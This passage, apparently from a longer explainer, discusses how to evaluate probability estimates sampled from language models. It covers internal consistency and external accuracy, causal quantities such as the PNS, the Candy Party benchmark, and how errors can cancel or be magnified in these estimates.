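# Checking probability estimates sampled from language models: internal consistency, external accuracy and relative error

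## The two checks and the terms they need

A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. If an evaluator asks a model a thousand related yes-or-no questions, the share of yes answers is an estimate of a probability. Researchers use such estimates to study how well models reason about chance and about cause and effect. An evaluator can check an estimate in two ways. She can compare it with the true value, if that is known, or she can use different questions to estimate a second quantity that must have the same value and see whether the two estimates agree.

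The two checks are simplest to illustrate without probabilities. *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) uses a path from X to Z through Y. The step from X to Y costs 1.5 and the step from Y to Z costs 2.0, so the whole path costs 3.5. Suppose an evaluator asks a model for the cost of the path from X to Z and, separately, for the combined cost of the two steps. Both answers should be 3.5. Comparing each answer with 3.5 checks external accuracy. Comparing the answers with each other checks internal consistency, which the evaluator can do without knowing the right answer, provided they know that a path costs as much as its steps combined.

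Suppose she allows a margin of 0.25 in every comparison. Some possible pairs of answers:

| Answer for the whole path | Answer for the sum of the steps | Both within 0.25 of 3.5? | Within 0.25 of each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 3.5 | yes | yes |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | no | yes |
| 3.3 | 3.7 | yes | no |
| 3.5 | 4.5 | no | no |

The pair 3.3 and 3.7 passes on accuracy but fails on consistency. Each answer is only 0.2 from the truth, but the errors are in opposite directions, so the answers are 0.4 apart. This could not happen without a margin, since two answers that both equal 3.5 also equal each other. The pair 3.5 and 4.5 fails on accuracy even though one answer is exactly right, because Maasch and colleagues require both answers to match the truth. An evaluator who had asked only about the whole path would have seen only the correct answer.

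### What a sampled probability estimate is

A sampled probability estimate is a probability that an evaluator computes from many model responses. Typically, she writes a story problem, draws a new set of background facts for each copy, and asks the same yes-or-no question every time. Each set of facts is called a context. If the model answers yes in 640 of 1,000 contexts, the estimate is 0.64. She may also sample several responses to the same prompt, called replicates.

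Two other numbers pass for "the model's probability", and neither is the same thing.

The probability that a model states in words can differ from the estimate obtained by sampling its answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to draw one outcome per call from a 70/30 split between A and B. It produced A in all 200 calls, so the sampled estimate of A's probability was 1.00. When asked in a single call to describe the split, it gave 0.70 and 0.30, which it could repeat from the prompt. But the gap remained on 100 opinion-survey questions where the prompt did not contain the answer. The model's described distributions differed from the real survey results by 0.22 on average, on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1, while pooled answers from simulated respondents were off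 by 0.46.

This warning applies more to replicates than to contexts. Repeating one prompt shows the spread of a model's answers to that prompt, and there may be no spread. When the contexts differ, the correct answer varies between them, so the share of yes answers can be right even if the model always gives the same answer to a given context.

The other number is a token probability. Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token, so an evaluator with access to these figures can read off the probability of "yes". This probability depends heavily on the text that comes before. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answers fixed and changed only the text before them, across five open models and four sets of questions. The answers' average token score was 0.149 after a bare question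 and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them.

Wagner and Abend (2025) raise a deeper objection in *Express Your Doubts*, that a token probability need not be the probability of an event even when the model is working perfectly. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that imitates written text will produce "heads" as often as people write it, which may be more than 60% of the time. A model meant to guess correctly should output "heads" every time, so its probability for that token should be 1 rather than 0.6. Wagner and Abend conclude that, without training a separate estimator, the sound approach is to have the model report the probability explicitly.

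Their argument also applies to replicates, because sampling one prompt many times approximates the token probability (they mention this as a workaround for models whose token probabilities are hidden). The argument is much weaker against a share taken over contexts, because if every context settles the answer as yes or no, the evaluator wants the model to always give the best answer.

Estimates from token probabilities and from sampling can be highly correlated but still differ in value. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) measured models' belief that various entities were real in both ways, using another model to grade the sampled replies. The two measures had a correlation of 0.974 across 72 combinations of model, training and entity type. But for one model, on fictional entities, one training method's lead over another was 33.8 percentage points when measured by token probability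 and 15.8 when measured by sampling.

### The checks in symbols

Ground truth is the true value of the quantity being estimated. The evaluator knows it because she constructed the problem, a dataset records it, or it is now clear whether the event happened.

Write *q* for the true value and *a* for an estimate of it. Let θ be an error function, which takes two values and returns the size of the discrepancy between them, and let δ be the tolerance, the largest error that still passes. The definitions of Maasch and colleagues then come to this:

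- External accuracy: θ(*q*, *a*) ≤ δ.
- Internal consistency: if *q*₁ = *q*₂, then θ(*a*₁, *a*₂) ≤ δ.

The simplest choice for θ is the absolute error, |*a*₁ − *a*₂|. Maasch and colleagues do not specify θ in their definitions, but their experiments use a relative error, which is the absolute error divided by a reference value.

The second definition applies only if *q*₁ = *q*₂, and that equality has to come from theory. In the path example it comes from arithmetic, and in other cases from the laws of probability or the structure of a causal problem. The evaluator can run the check without any ground truth as long as the theory is right. Otherwise, two estimates that disagree may both be correct.

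Usually one of the two is a direct estimate, which comes from asking about the quantity itself, and the other is a composed estimate, which combines estimates of the parts. In the path example, the model adds the parts. In the probability tests of Maasch and colleagues, the evaluator combines them, so any error in the composed estimate comes from the model's answers about the parts.

If two estimates each have an absolute error of at most δ, they can differ from each other by up to 2δ. This is why 3.3 and 3.7 were both accurate but inconsistent with each other.

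### Names that mean something else elsewhere

Maasch and colleagues call the first check "external validity", but most researchers use that phrase for generalisation, meaning whether a study's result also holds for other people, places or times. "External accuracy" is a safer name because the check measures only closeness to the truth on one task. Maasch and colleagues themselves note that success on one task does not imply success once the wording, the causal structure or the quantity changes.

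"Internal consistency" has an older meaning in psychometrics, the study of mental tests and questionnaires, where it is agreement among test items that should all measure the same trait. Psychometricians usually summarise it with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic they calculate from the correlations between items. Perfectly correlated estimates need not be equal. For example, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 correlate perfectly with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, yet every pair differs by a factor of two. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (2024) uses the phrase differently, applying it to the inner workings of the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

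The term most likely to mislead is "self-consistency". *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) popularized it as the name of a method for getting better answers. The user samples many lines of reasoning for one question (40 in the paper's main experiments) and keeps the most common final answer. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% correct to 74.4%. The method relies on repeatability, the agreement among repeated answers to the same question.

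A model's estimates can be repeatable without being internally consistent, and vice versa. If a model returns 3.5 for the whole path and 4.5 for the sum of the steps, forty times out of forty, its estimates are perfectly repeatable but internally inconsistent. If it returns 3 half the time and 4 half the time for both questions, its estimates have poor repeatability, but their averages agree.

Researchers use even "self-consistency" in different ways. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), some use it to mean reasoning without self-contradiction. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses it for the rate at which a model applies a concept the same way when generating something and when evaluating it. The "compositional self-consistency" of *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (2023) is closest to the internal check, but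 it compares single answers rather than probabilities. The evaluator replaces one part of an arithmetic expression with the model's own answer for that part and checks whether the final result stays the same. Given (2 + 3) × 4, the evaluator would first ask for 2 + 3 and then put the model's answer in its place. Another survey, *Consistency in Language Models* (2025), finds no commonly accepted definition of consistency for language models, so readers have to check what each study compared.

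### The causal terms

The probabilities in the experiments of Maasch and colleagues can be multiplied to give composite probabilities, much as path costs can be added, provided the causal structure is of the right kind. Stating these probabilities requires a few terms from causal inference.

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects. In the main test problem, guests at a party are happy or not depending on how many candies they receive and on which other guests are happy. Xinyu is happy if she gets at least seven candies. Ara is happy if Xinyu is happy or if he gets at least seven himself, so the graph has an arrow from Xinyu's happiness to Ara's.

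An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013, first published in 2000) describe it as replacing the variable's equation in the model with a constant. We write do(X = 1) for switching the cause on and do(X = 0) for switching it off. Intervening is different from observing. If we observe that Xinyu is happy, we can infer that she got at least seven candies, but if we intervene to make her happy, we learn nothing about her candies.

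The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average outcome under do(X = 1) minus the average outcome under do(X = 0). For a yes-or-no outcome, the average is the probability of yes.

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the probability that the effect would occur if the cause were present and would not occur if the cause were absent. Both conditions must hold in the same case, which makes the PNS hard to measure in people. As Tian and Pearl note, nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, who either took the pill or did not.

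Assuming monotonicity removes the difficulty. Monotonicity means that switching the cause on never switches the effect off, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". The table illustrates it with 100 people who have headaches and a pill that may relieve them. Each person is one of four types, and the table counts each type when monotonicity holds and when it fails.

| | Monotonicity holds | Monotonicity fails |
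|---|---|---|
| Relief with or without the pill | 20 | 20 |
| Relief only with the pill | 30 | 30 |
| No relief either way | 50 | 40 |
| Relief only without the pill | 0 | 10 |
| **Total with relief if all take it** | 50 | 50 |
| **Total with relief if none take it** | 20 | 30 |

The PNS is the share of people who get relief only with the pill, 0.30 in both worlds. Where monotonicity holds, the two interventional probabilities are 0.50 and 0.20, and their difference is also 0.30. The subtraction works because the people who get relief either way appear in both totals and cancel, which leaves only those for whom the pill makes the difference. In symbols:

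PNS = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))

For a yes-or-no outcome the right-hand side is the ATE, so under monotonicity the PNS and the ATE are the same number.

When monotonicity fails, the difference 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 underestimates the PNS, because the ten people the pill harms offset ten of those it helps. From the two probabilities alone, an experimenter could conclude only that the PNS lies between 0.20 and 0.50, using Tian and Pearl's bounds.

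The assumption has to hold in each individual case, with each person's response fixed in advance. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) studies a weaker version, in which chance plays a part in each case and the cause never lowers the probability of the effect. The difference is then only a lower bound on the PNS. The upper bound can be as much as a quarter of the way from the difference to 1, so if the difference is 0.30, the PNS could be as high as 0.475.

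The candy problem avoids this complication. Its rules are deterministic and join conditions with "or", so making Xinyu happy can never make Ara unhappy, and the true PNS is exactly the difference. A model's answers, however, may break these rules. In some contexts, Ara may be unhappy in the model's answers if Xinyu is happy, and happy if Xinyu is not. Each such pair of answers lowers the difference but does not change the number of contexts in which the model's answers make Ara happy if and only if Xinyu is. Subtracting the two shares would then give a different estimate of the PNS than counting those contexts directly.

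## Turning yes-or-no answers into probability estimates

Maasch and colleagues call the candy problem Candy Party. The model only has to answer yes-or-no questions about thousands of imaginary parties, so it never has to state a probability.

### The party and its graph

Every prompt begins with the same story about eight guests. A guest is happy if he or she gets at least seven candies, or if any of certain other guests is happy:

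| Guest | Also happy if any of these is happy |
|---|---|
| Xinyu (X) | nobody |
| Ara (A) | Xinyu |
| Becca (B) | Xinyu |
| Celine (C) | Xinyu, Ara, Becca |
| Daphne (D) | Celine |
| Emma (E) | Daphne |
| Fox (F) | Daphne, Emma |
| Yasmin (Y) | Emma, Fox |

Each of the eleven names in the right-hand column stands for an arrow in the causal graph. Any effect of Xinyu's happiness on Yasmin's has to pass through Celine and then Daphne, so the route from X to Y has three stages: X to C, C to D, and D to Y. The researchers estimate the PNS for each stage, for the longer stretches X to D and C to Y, and for the whole route. The story includes some of these relationships, such as the rule that Celine's happiness makes Daphne happy, but a model has to infer that Xinyu's happiness makes Yasmin happy.

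After the rules, the prompt gives the context, which is the number of candies each of the eight guests received. In one example, Xinyu gets 4, Ara 6, Becca 5, Celine 10, Daphne 1, Emma 1, Fox 4 and Yasmin 3.

### Two questions about each party

To estimate the PNS for Xinyu and Celine, the researchers ask two questions about each context. The factual question is whether Celine is happy. The counterfactual question is the same but follows an intervention: "Now, suppose that Xinyu is happy regardless of the candy distribution." Both end with a request to be as concise as possible, which discourages a model from working through the rules in writing. Four of the seven models therefore also answered a chain-of-thought version, which opens with two worked examples.

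Two questions are enough because the factual answer supplies half of the comparison. In the context above, Xinyu has only 4 candies and is unhappy, so the factual answer already gives Celine's state with Xinyu unhappy, and only Celine's state with Xinyu happy needs an intervention. If Xinyu had 10 candies and so were happy, the counterfactual question would suppose that she is not happy. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out this rule. The Candy Party paper, by the same five researchers, does not state the rule explicitly, but all its printed prompts follow it.

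The next table gives the correct answers for four contexts. The first two come from the paper and the other two are made up.

| Candies for X, A, B, C | Is Celine happy? | Second question supposes | Celine if Xinyu is happy | Celine if Xinyu is unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 6, 5, 10 | yes | Xinyu is happy | happy | happy |
| 10, 5, 8, 5 | yes | Xinyu is not happy | happy | happy |
| 3, 2, 6, 5 | no | Xinyu is happy | happy | unhappy |
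| 9, 4, 1, 6 | yes | Xinyu is not happy | happy | unhappy |

Celine is happy in all four contexts if Xinyu is happy, and in two of the four if Xinyu is not, so the estimated PNS is 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50.

Maasch and colleagues describe this as using the model to simulate counterfactual data, an approach they take partly from González and Nori. An evaluator can get both outcomes for the same party by asking about it twice and changing only Xinyu's mood, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

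One drawback is that the two halves of the comparison can rest on different kinds of question. Suppose each guest has a 40% chance of getting enough candies. Daphne is then happy in 92% of contexts, because she is happy if any of five guests, herself included, gets enough. For the PNS from Daphne to Yasmin, 92% of the answers about a happy Daphne would come from factual questions, and 92% of the answers about an unhappy Daphne from counterfactual ones. Hüyük and colleagues found that Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, made many more errors on a counterfactual question than on a factual one. Such errors would mostly affect the unhappy-Daphne side of the subtraction, with little on the other side to offset them. In CCR.GB, the public benchmark that grew out of this work, Maasch and colleagues instead ask two interventional questions about each context, one with the cause switched on and one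 with it off.

### The true values

The external check needs the true PNS, which follows from the rules of the story. Let *q* be the chance that a guest's own candies fall short of seven, and assume that it is the same for every guest and that the counts are independent. If Xinyu is happy, Celine always is, so the first probability is 1. If Xinyu is unhappy, Celine is unhappy only when Ara, Becca and Celine herself all fall short, which has probability *q*³. So

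PNS from X to C = 1 − (1 − *q*³) = *q*³

For the other pairs too, the PNS is the chance that everyone who could make the effect happen without the cause has too few candies.

| Cause and effect | Guests who must all fall short | PNS | *q* = 0.3 | *q* = 0.6 | *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X to C | A, B, C | *q*³ | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.343 |
| C to D | D | *q* | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| D to Y | E, F, Y | *q*³ | 0.027 | 0.216 | 0.343 |
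| X to D | A, B, C, D | *q*⁴ | 0.008 | 0.130 | 0.240 |
| C to Y | D, E, F, Y | *q*⁴ | 0.008 | 0.130 | 0.240 |
| X to Y | A, B, C, D, E, F, Y | *q*⁷ | 0.0002 | 0.028 | 0.082 |

Multiplying the three stages gives *q*³ × *q* × *q*³ = *q*⁷, the value for the whole route. The internal check uses this equality.

The table has three columns of values because it is unclear which *q* the experiment used. If the candy counts are whole numbers drawn evenly from 1 to 10, six of the ten fall short of the threshold of seven, so *q* is 0.6. But Maasch and colleagues give the chance that a guest's own candies are enough as 0.1 times the threshold, or 0.7, which makes *q* 0.3. This formula looks backwards, since it makes a guest who needs more candies more likely to be happy. It would make more sense as the chance of falling short, but *q* would then be 0.7, which is still higher than the 0.6 expected from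 even draws.

The examples printed in the paper offer some evidence. They include six different contexts with a threshold of seven, and 16 of the 48 candy counts in those contexts reach seven. If the formula were right as written, we would expect about 34. We would expect about 19 for *q* = 0.6 and 14 for *q* = 0.7, and 16 is compatible with both. The researchers chose most of these contexts to illustrate models' mistakes, so they are not a random sample, but the gap between 16 and 34 is large. A *q* of 0.3 would also make the experiment nearly useless for X to Y, because about four in five sets of 1,000 contexts would contain no party where Xinyu's mood decided Yasmin's.

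The paper does not make clear which value of *q* the researchers used, but the project's public code should show it. The calculations below use *q* = 0.6 as an illustration.

### From replies to true or false

Models reply in sentences, but the calculation needs a yes or a no. The researchers therefore give each question and reply to a second model, Meta's Llama 3, and tell it to answer only TRUE or FALSE. The instructions list phrases that count as true, such as "yes" and "it holds", and phrases that count as false, such as "no" and "incorrect". *Graphical Perspectives on Causal Reasoning* (Maasch, 2025) identifies this second model as the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which is also one of the models under test. When labeling replies, Llama 3 always picks the most probable next token, so in principle a given reply gets the same label every time.

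Even a consistent label can be wrong. Some replies go through the guests one by one, so the converter has to find the verdict on the guest in the question among several others. It also has to turn every reply into a yes or a no, even a reply that the answer cannot be determined. The paper gives no error rate for this step.

Even a low error rate in the converter could make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose the tested model is perfect but the converter flips 2% of its replies at random. A true share of *p* then becomes 0.02 + 0.96*p* on average. The 0.02 cancels in the subtraction, so the direct estimate of the PNS for X to Y is 4% too low. The composed estimate multiplies three values that are each 4% too low, which leaves 0.96³, or about 88.5%, of the true value. The two estimates differ by nearly 8%, and an evaluator could wrongly attribute that gap to the model. The model's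 own errors would have the same effect if they were equally random.

Subtraction is less affected by such errors than a direct count of the contexts where Yasmin is happy if and only if Xinyu is. With the same 2% of flips and a true PNS of 0.028, subtraction gives 0.027 on average and counting gives 0.046. In 97% of contexts Yasmin is happy either way, but a single flip can make her happiness seem to depend on Xinyu's. Counting includes all of these false cases, while subtraction offsets them with cases where a flip makes Yasmin seem happy only if Xinyu isn't.

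### One thousand estimates from the same parties

For each cause-effect pair, Maasch and colleagues draw 1,000 contexts, ask two questions about each, and sample five answers to each question. This gives 10,000 responses per pair, half factual and half counterfactual, and 60,000 per model across the six pairs.

To calculate one estimate of the PNS, they randomly pick one of the five replicates for each of the 2,000 questions, which gives 1,000 factual and 1,000 counterfactual answers. They do this 1,000 times, drawing from all five replicates each time, to get 1,000 estimates for each pair. They multiply the estimates for the parts to get a composed estimate.

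The 1,000 estimates are much less informative than 1,000 separate experiments because they all reuse the same contexts and the same 10,000 responses. The estimates can differ only on questions where the model's five replicates disagree, and each changed answer moves an estimate by 0.001. If the replicates disagree on ten of the 2,000 questions, the estimates can be at most 0.010 apart. The spread of the estimates measures the randomness in the model's answers to a fixed set of questions.

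It leaves out the uncertainty from drawing the contexts. Xinyu's happiness decides Yasmin's in 28 of 1,000 contexts on average, but one set of 1,000 might contain 23 such contexts and another 34. A model that never made a mistake would produce a thousand estimates of 0.023 on the first set and a thousand of 0.034 on the second. Neither set of estimates would have any spread, even though a new draw of contexts could change the result by half. To capture this uncertainty, the evaluator would have to resample the contexts as well as the replicates.

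The draw can also distort the external check, depending on how the researchers calculated the true PNS. If they used the theoretical value of 0.028, the perfect model's estimate of 0.023 would have an error of 18%. If they used the true share in the contexts in the prompts, the error would be zero. The paper does not specify which they used. The software they released for generating similar problems calculates the PNS from sampled data, which suggests that the true value in the experiment may also come from a sample, though not necessarily from the contexts in the prompts. Anyone repeating the experiment can avoid the problem by calculating the true PNS from the correct answers for those contexts.

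### Asking for the number outright

An evaluator could instead ask the model for the PNS itself, which Maasch and colleagues note their framework allows. They contrast their method with CLadder, a benchmark by Jin and colleagues in which the model does the whole causal calculation in one reply, on graphs of three or four variables.

Asking a model directly for the probability takes one reply instead of the 10,000 used in sampling, but the prompt has to contain more information. The Candy Party prompt describes a single party and omits how the candy counts are drawn, so the PNS has no definite value. Given that information, a model would still have to identify the PNS as the right quantity, find the seven guests who matter, and calculate 0.6⁷.

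If the final number is wrong, the model may have misread the story, chosen the wrong formula or made an arithmetic mistake, and the evaluator can't tell which from the number alone. Sampling rules out the last two, because the evaluator chooses the formula and does the arithmetic. The model only has to compare candy counts with seven, but Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, got even this comparison wrong. When Celine had 10 candies, it replied that she "wants at least 7 candies but got only 10" and was therefore unhappy. To separate problems with numerical reasoning from problems with causal reasoning, the researchers' software can also generate a story called Flower Garden, which requires no reasoning about numbers.

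The sampled replies also show where a model misread the story. In one reply with chain-of-thought prompting, GPT-4o stated that Celine was happy and then concluded that Daphne was not, although the story makes Daphne happy whenever Celine is. In another, GPT-4o had to work out whether Yasmin would be happy if Daphne were unhappy. It considered Emma but overlooked Fox, who had 10 candies and would have made Yasmin happy.

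These two mistakes, both from prompts for the PNS from Daphne to Yasmin, can cancel in the estimate. The first was an answer that Yasmin was unhappy in a context where Daphne's happiness should have made the difference, which lowers the estimate by 0.001. The second made Daphne's happiness appear decisive where it was not, which raises the estimate by 0.001 if GPT-4o answered the factual question about that party correctly. Mistakes can also cancel within one context. When Llama 2 had to suppose that Xinyu was happy, it again replied that Celine, with her 10 candies, was unhappy. Both correct answers were yes and Llama 2 answered no both times, but the difference between the two answers is zero in either case.

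An accurate PNS can therefore come from a model that gets many individual parties wrong. Hüyük and colleagues raise this problem for related causal probabilities and propose measures that assess each context separately. One is the necessity inconsistency rate, the share of contexts in which the model's two answers lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the cause was necessary for the effect. An evaluator who has kept the sampled replies and knows the correct answers can calculate this rate without querying the model again. She cannot calculate it from a single probability that the model stated directly, although she would then have only one reply to convert and could check it by eye.

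## Checking an estimate against a known true value

The true value for the external check can come from an invented problem, a large dataset or an event whose outcome becomes known, and each source has drawbacks.

### Where the true value comes from

In an invented problem such as Candy Party, the true probability follows from the rules, so it has no sampling error. The model is also unlikely to have seen the answer before, because the evaluator can draw new numbers. However, a model that does well on problems about candies may not do well on questions about patients or prices. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* raises the further objection that a model learned about the real world in training but reads about an invented one in the prompt. The researchers therefore described an invented causal world in text and trained models on the descriptions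 before asking them questions.

Datasets supply true values for real quantities. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) used ten US datasets, including a census survey and the FBI's arrest statistics, for 169 tasks such as estimating the share of people of each age who have ever used marijuana. But many datasets cover only a sample of the population, and a model may have read the published results in training. Three of the four datasets on which models scored best have detailed tables online. To check for memorization, Plečko and colleagues compared scores with question entropy, their proxy for whether a model saw the question in training, and found no relation. That test could miss a model that had learned the table without seeing the question.

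A model can't have read the outcome of a future event. However, the evaluator has to wait for that outcome, and it will be a yes or a no rather than a probability. If a model gave an event a 70% chance and the event happened, we can't say that the error was 0.30, because 70% may have been exactly right. The evaluator has to pool many forecasts, and even then she can estimate the error only roughly. If 100 independent events each have a 70% chance, anywhere from 61 to 79 of them could easily happen.

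Asking about past events avoids the wait for outcomes but allows temporal leakage, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that the many forms of leakage make published results hard to trust. Asking about events whose outcomes are still unknown reduces the problem, but as *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes, each question expires when its outcome is known, so the evaluator needs a steady supply of new ones.

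### When the true value is itself an estimate

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for 178 statistics: 74 from NHANES (a US health survey), 61 from PitchBook (a database of company finance) and 43 from Glassdoor job listings. They defined most of the statistics using up to three randomly chosen conditions, so that a model was unlikely to have read the answers. One example is the mean weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level.

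As conditions are added, fewer people meet them all and the average gets noisier. Renda and colleagues therefore skipped groups below a minimum size. They also kept a statistic only if it differed from the overall average by at least 5% and by more than its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error. The standard-error rule is lenient, because even if the conditions made no difference, chance would move the average by more than one standard error about a third of the time. Keeping only statistics that differ from the overall average also favors those that chance pushed away from it, so a model with perfect knowledge of the population would look slightly wrong.

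Each model gave a probability distribution for the statistic, and the researchers took the distribution's mean as the model's estimate. They compared this with an estimate from a few records drawn at random from the same group. The table shows how often the estimate from OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the true value than the estimate from the records.

| Dataset | Closer than 5 records | Closer than 30 records |
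|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 74.3% | 37.8% |
| PitchBook | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Glassdoor | 37.0% | 8.7% |

The PitchBook figure probably stays level because a few huge companies dominate the averages, so even 30 records give a poor estimate. Renda and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, o3-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-235B, all from 2024 or 2025. Most models had average errors at least as large as those of five records. The estimates were still useful as a starting point. When the researchers combined o4-mini's estimate with five records, the result beat the records alone about 70% of the time in all three datasets.

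In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient with certain characteristics had a given condition. In their diabetes task, the true value was the share of people with those characteristics who reported diabetes or prediabetes in the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a large US telephone survey. A second task used hospital records on heart disease, and two more used probability models that a pediatric expert had built. For each task, they asked about 200 cases, five times each. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

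To limit noise, they used only groups of at least 100 patients. In a group of 100, half of whom have the condition, the standard error of the recorded share is 0.05, so even a perfect estimate could differ from it by 0.10. A higher minimum would reduce the noise but exclude rarer combinations of characteristics, which are the least likely to appear in a model's training data.

The diabetes data have another problem that no minimum would fix. The survey records whether a doctor has told the respondent that they have diabetes or prediabetes, so people with undiagnosed diabetes count as healthy. But the prompt asked whether the patient had the condition. A model that correctly allowed for undiagnosed cases would give a higher probability than the survey and look inaccurate.

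Plečko and colleagues designed their scoring so that models do not lose points for differences that sampling error could explain. They drew new samples from each dataset, with replacement, and measured how far these fell from the original. A model gets the full 100 points if its estimates are within the distance that contains about 95% of the new samples.

### Right totals from wrong answers

Whenever an estimate is a share of yes answers, wrong yes answers and wrong no answers can cancel out, as in Candy Party. Suppose an evaluator asks a yes-or-no question about 1,000 contexts, and the correct answer is yes in 400 of them.

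| | Model answers yes | Model answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is yes | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Correct answer is no | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| **Total** | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The model's estimate is 0.40, which is exactly right, although 120 of its answers are wrong. The 60 false yeses replace the 60 false noes in the count. In general, for a share of yes answers:

- error in the estimate = (false yeses − false noes) / contexts
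- error rate of the answers = (false yeses + false noes) / contexts

The error in the estimate therefore cannot exceed the error rate, but it can be far smaller. For example, 400 false yeses and 400 false noes would cancel out, leaving the estimate at 0.40.

Whether the errors cancel depends on the mix of contexts. This model misses 15% of the true yeses and wrongly answers yes to 10% of the true noes. In a set where 800 of the 1,000 correct answers are yes, the same rates give 120 false noes and only 20 false yeses, so the estimate is 0.70 when the truth is 0.80. Drawing more contexts from the original mix would not have revealed this error.

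When the prompt does not determine each person's answer, predicting more individuals correctly can make the estimate for the whole group less accurate. Suppose 60% of people with a certain background agree with a statement. The best guess for each person is "agree", and a model that always gives that answer is correct for 60% of them but puts the share who agree at 100%. A model that answers "agree" at random 60% of the time gets the share right but is correct for only 52% of them. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports this kind of conflict, in which prompt changes that brought the answers closer to those of individual respondents could worsen the fit to the overall distribution.

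### Checking the answers as well as the total

In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) dealt with cancellation by reporting error rates alongside the probabilities. They tested GPT-2, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on small mathematical problems and estimated two quantities related to the PNS. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred.

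In one problem, the cause is that a number is divisible by 3 and the effect is that it is divisible by 6. The researchers used every number from 1 to 400, asked a factual and a counterfactual question about each, and collected ten answers to each question. The true PN is 1, because no number is divisible by 6 without a factor of 3. The true PS is about 0.50, because adding a factor of 3 makes a number divisible by 6 only if the number is even. GPT-4's estimates were 0.984 and 0.505. GPT-3.5-turbo made almost no mistakes on the factual questions for the first 50 numbers, but got more than 25% of the counterfactual ones wrong.

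An error rate on its own can also mislead, because a few wrong answers can change PN a lot. González and Nori showed this by taking the correct counterfactual answers and flipping some at random. With 5% flipped, the estimated PN fell from 1 to between 0.5 and 0.9. With 20% flipped, it became negative, which is impossible for a probability. The formula they used explains why:

PN = [P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0))] / P(X = 1, Y = 1)

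Of the 400 numbers, 66 are divisible by 6, so P(Y = 1) and P(X = 1, Y = 1) are both 0.165. The probability after removing the factor of 3 should be zero. If a share *e* of the counterfactual answers is wrong, that probability becomes *e*, and the formula gives 1 − *e*/0.165. The result is 0.70 for an error rate of 5% and −0.21 for 20%, in line with the published results. Dividing by 0.165 magnifies the errors about sixfold. A negative probability is clearly wrong, but 0.70 is plausible, so the error is easier to miss.

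How much errors lower PN also depends on which answers the evaluator uses. The published results fit a calculation that estimates the probability without a factor of 3 from counterfactual answers alone, which cover only the 133 multiples of 3. The other 267 numbers have no factor of 3 to remove, so the evaluator could use their factual answers, as in Candy Party. If those answers were included and correct, error rates of 5% and 20% would lower PN only to 0.90 and 0.60.

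On the three main problems, only GPT-4's estimates for divisibility overlapped with the true values of both PN and PS. GPT-2 also had an accurate PN on a problem about whether the sum of three integers is even, but this result is doubtful because the formula for PN doesn't fit the problem. The formula assumes monotonicity, but changing one number from odd to even can make the sum either even or odd. By definition the true PN is 1, because changing that number's parity always changes the sum's. The formula gives 0, because half of all the sums are even whether that number is odd or even. González and Nori describe using the formula for the true values as well as the estimates, which would make the supposed true PN 0 instead of 1. A model that ignored the number could then score well, which may be what happened with GPT-2.

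Even when reported beside the probability, the two error rates don't show whether the mistakes fall in the same contexts. If a model gets 10 of 100 factual questions and 10 of 100 counterfactual questions wrong, the mistakes could affect from 10 to 20 contexts. The necessity inconsistency rate of Hüyük and colleagues, also from 2024, accounts for this overlap by classifying each context in one of three ways: the cause was necessary, it was not necessary, or necessity does not apply because the cause or the effect was absent. Despite its name, the rate measures external accuracy, since it compares each classification with the true one.

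Mistakes in different contexts can no longer cancel out in this rate, and if it is zero, the estimated PN must be correct. But the rate excludes contexts in which the cause was absent, because answers about them don't affect necessity. Hüyük and colleagues therefore average it with a matching rate for sufficiency and two more for the remaining cases.

They also showed that the error rates can fall without the verdicts improving. When they trained Phi-3-Mini on only factual or only counterfactual questions from a smaller candy puzzle, it made fewer mistakes on that type of question, but its inconsistency rate for sufficiency did not fall. Training that rewarded correct verdicts on pairs of answers reduced the inconsistency rate and both error rates. Newer models have long outperformed the ones in both papers, so the scores are of historical interest, but the same calculations apply to any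 model.

### What the check leaves open

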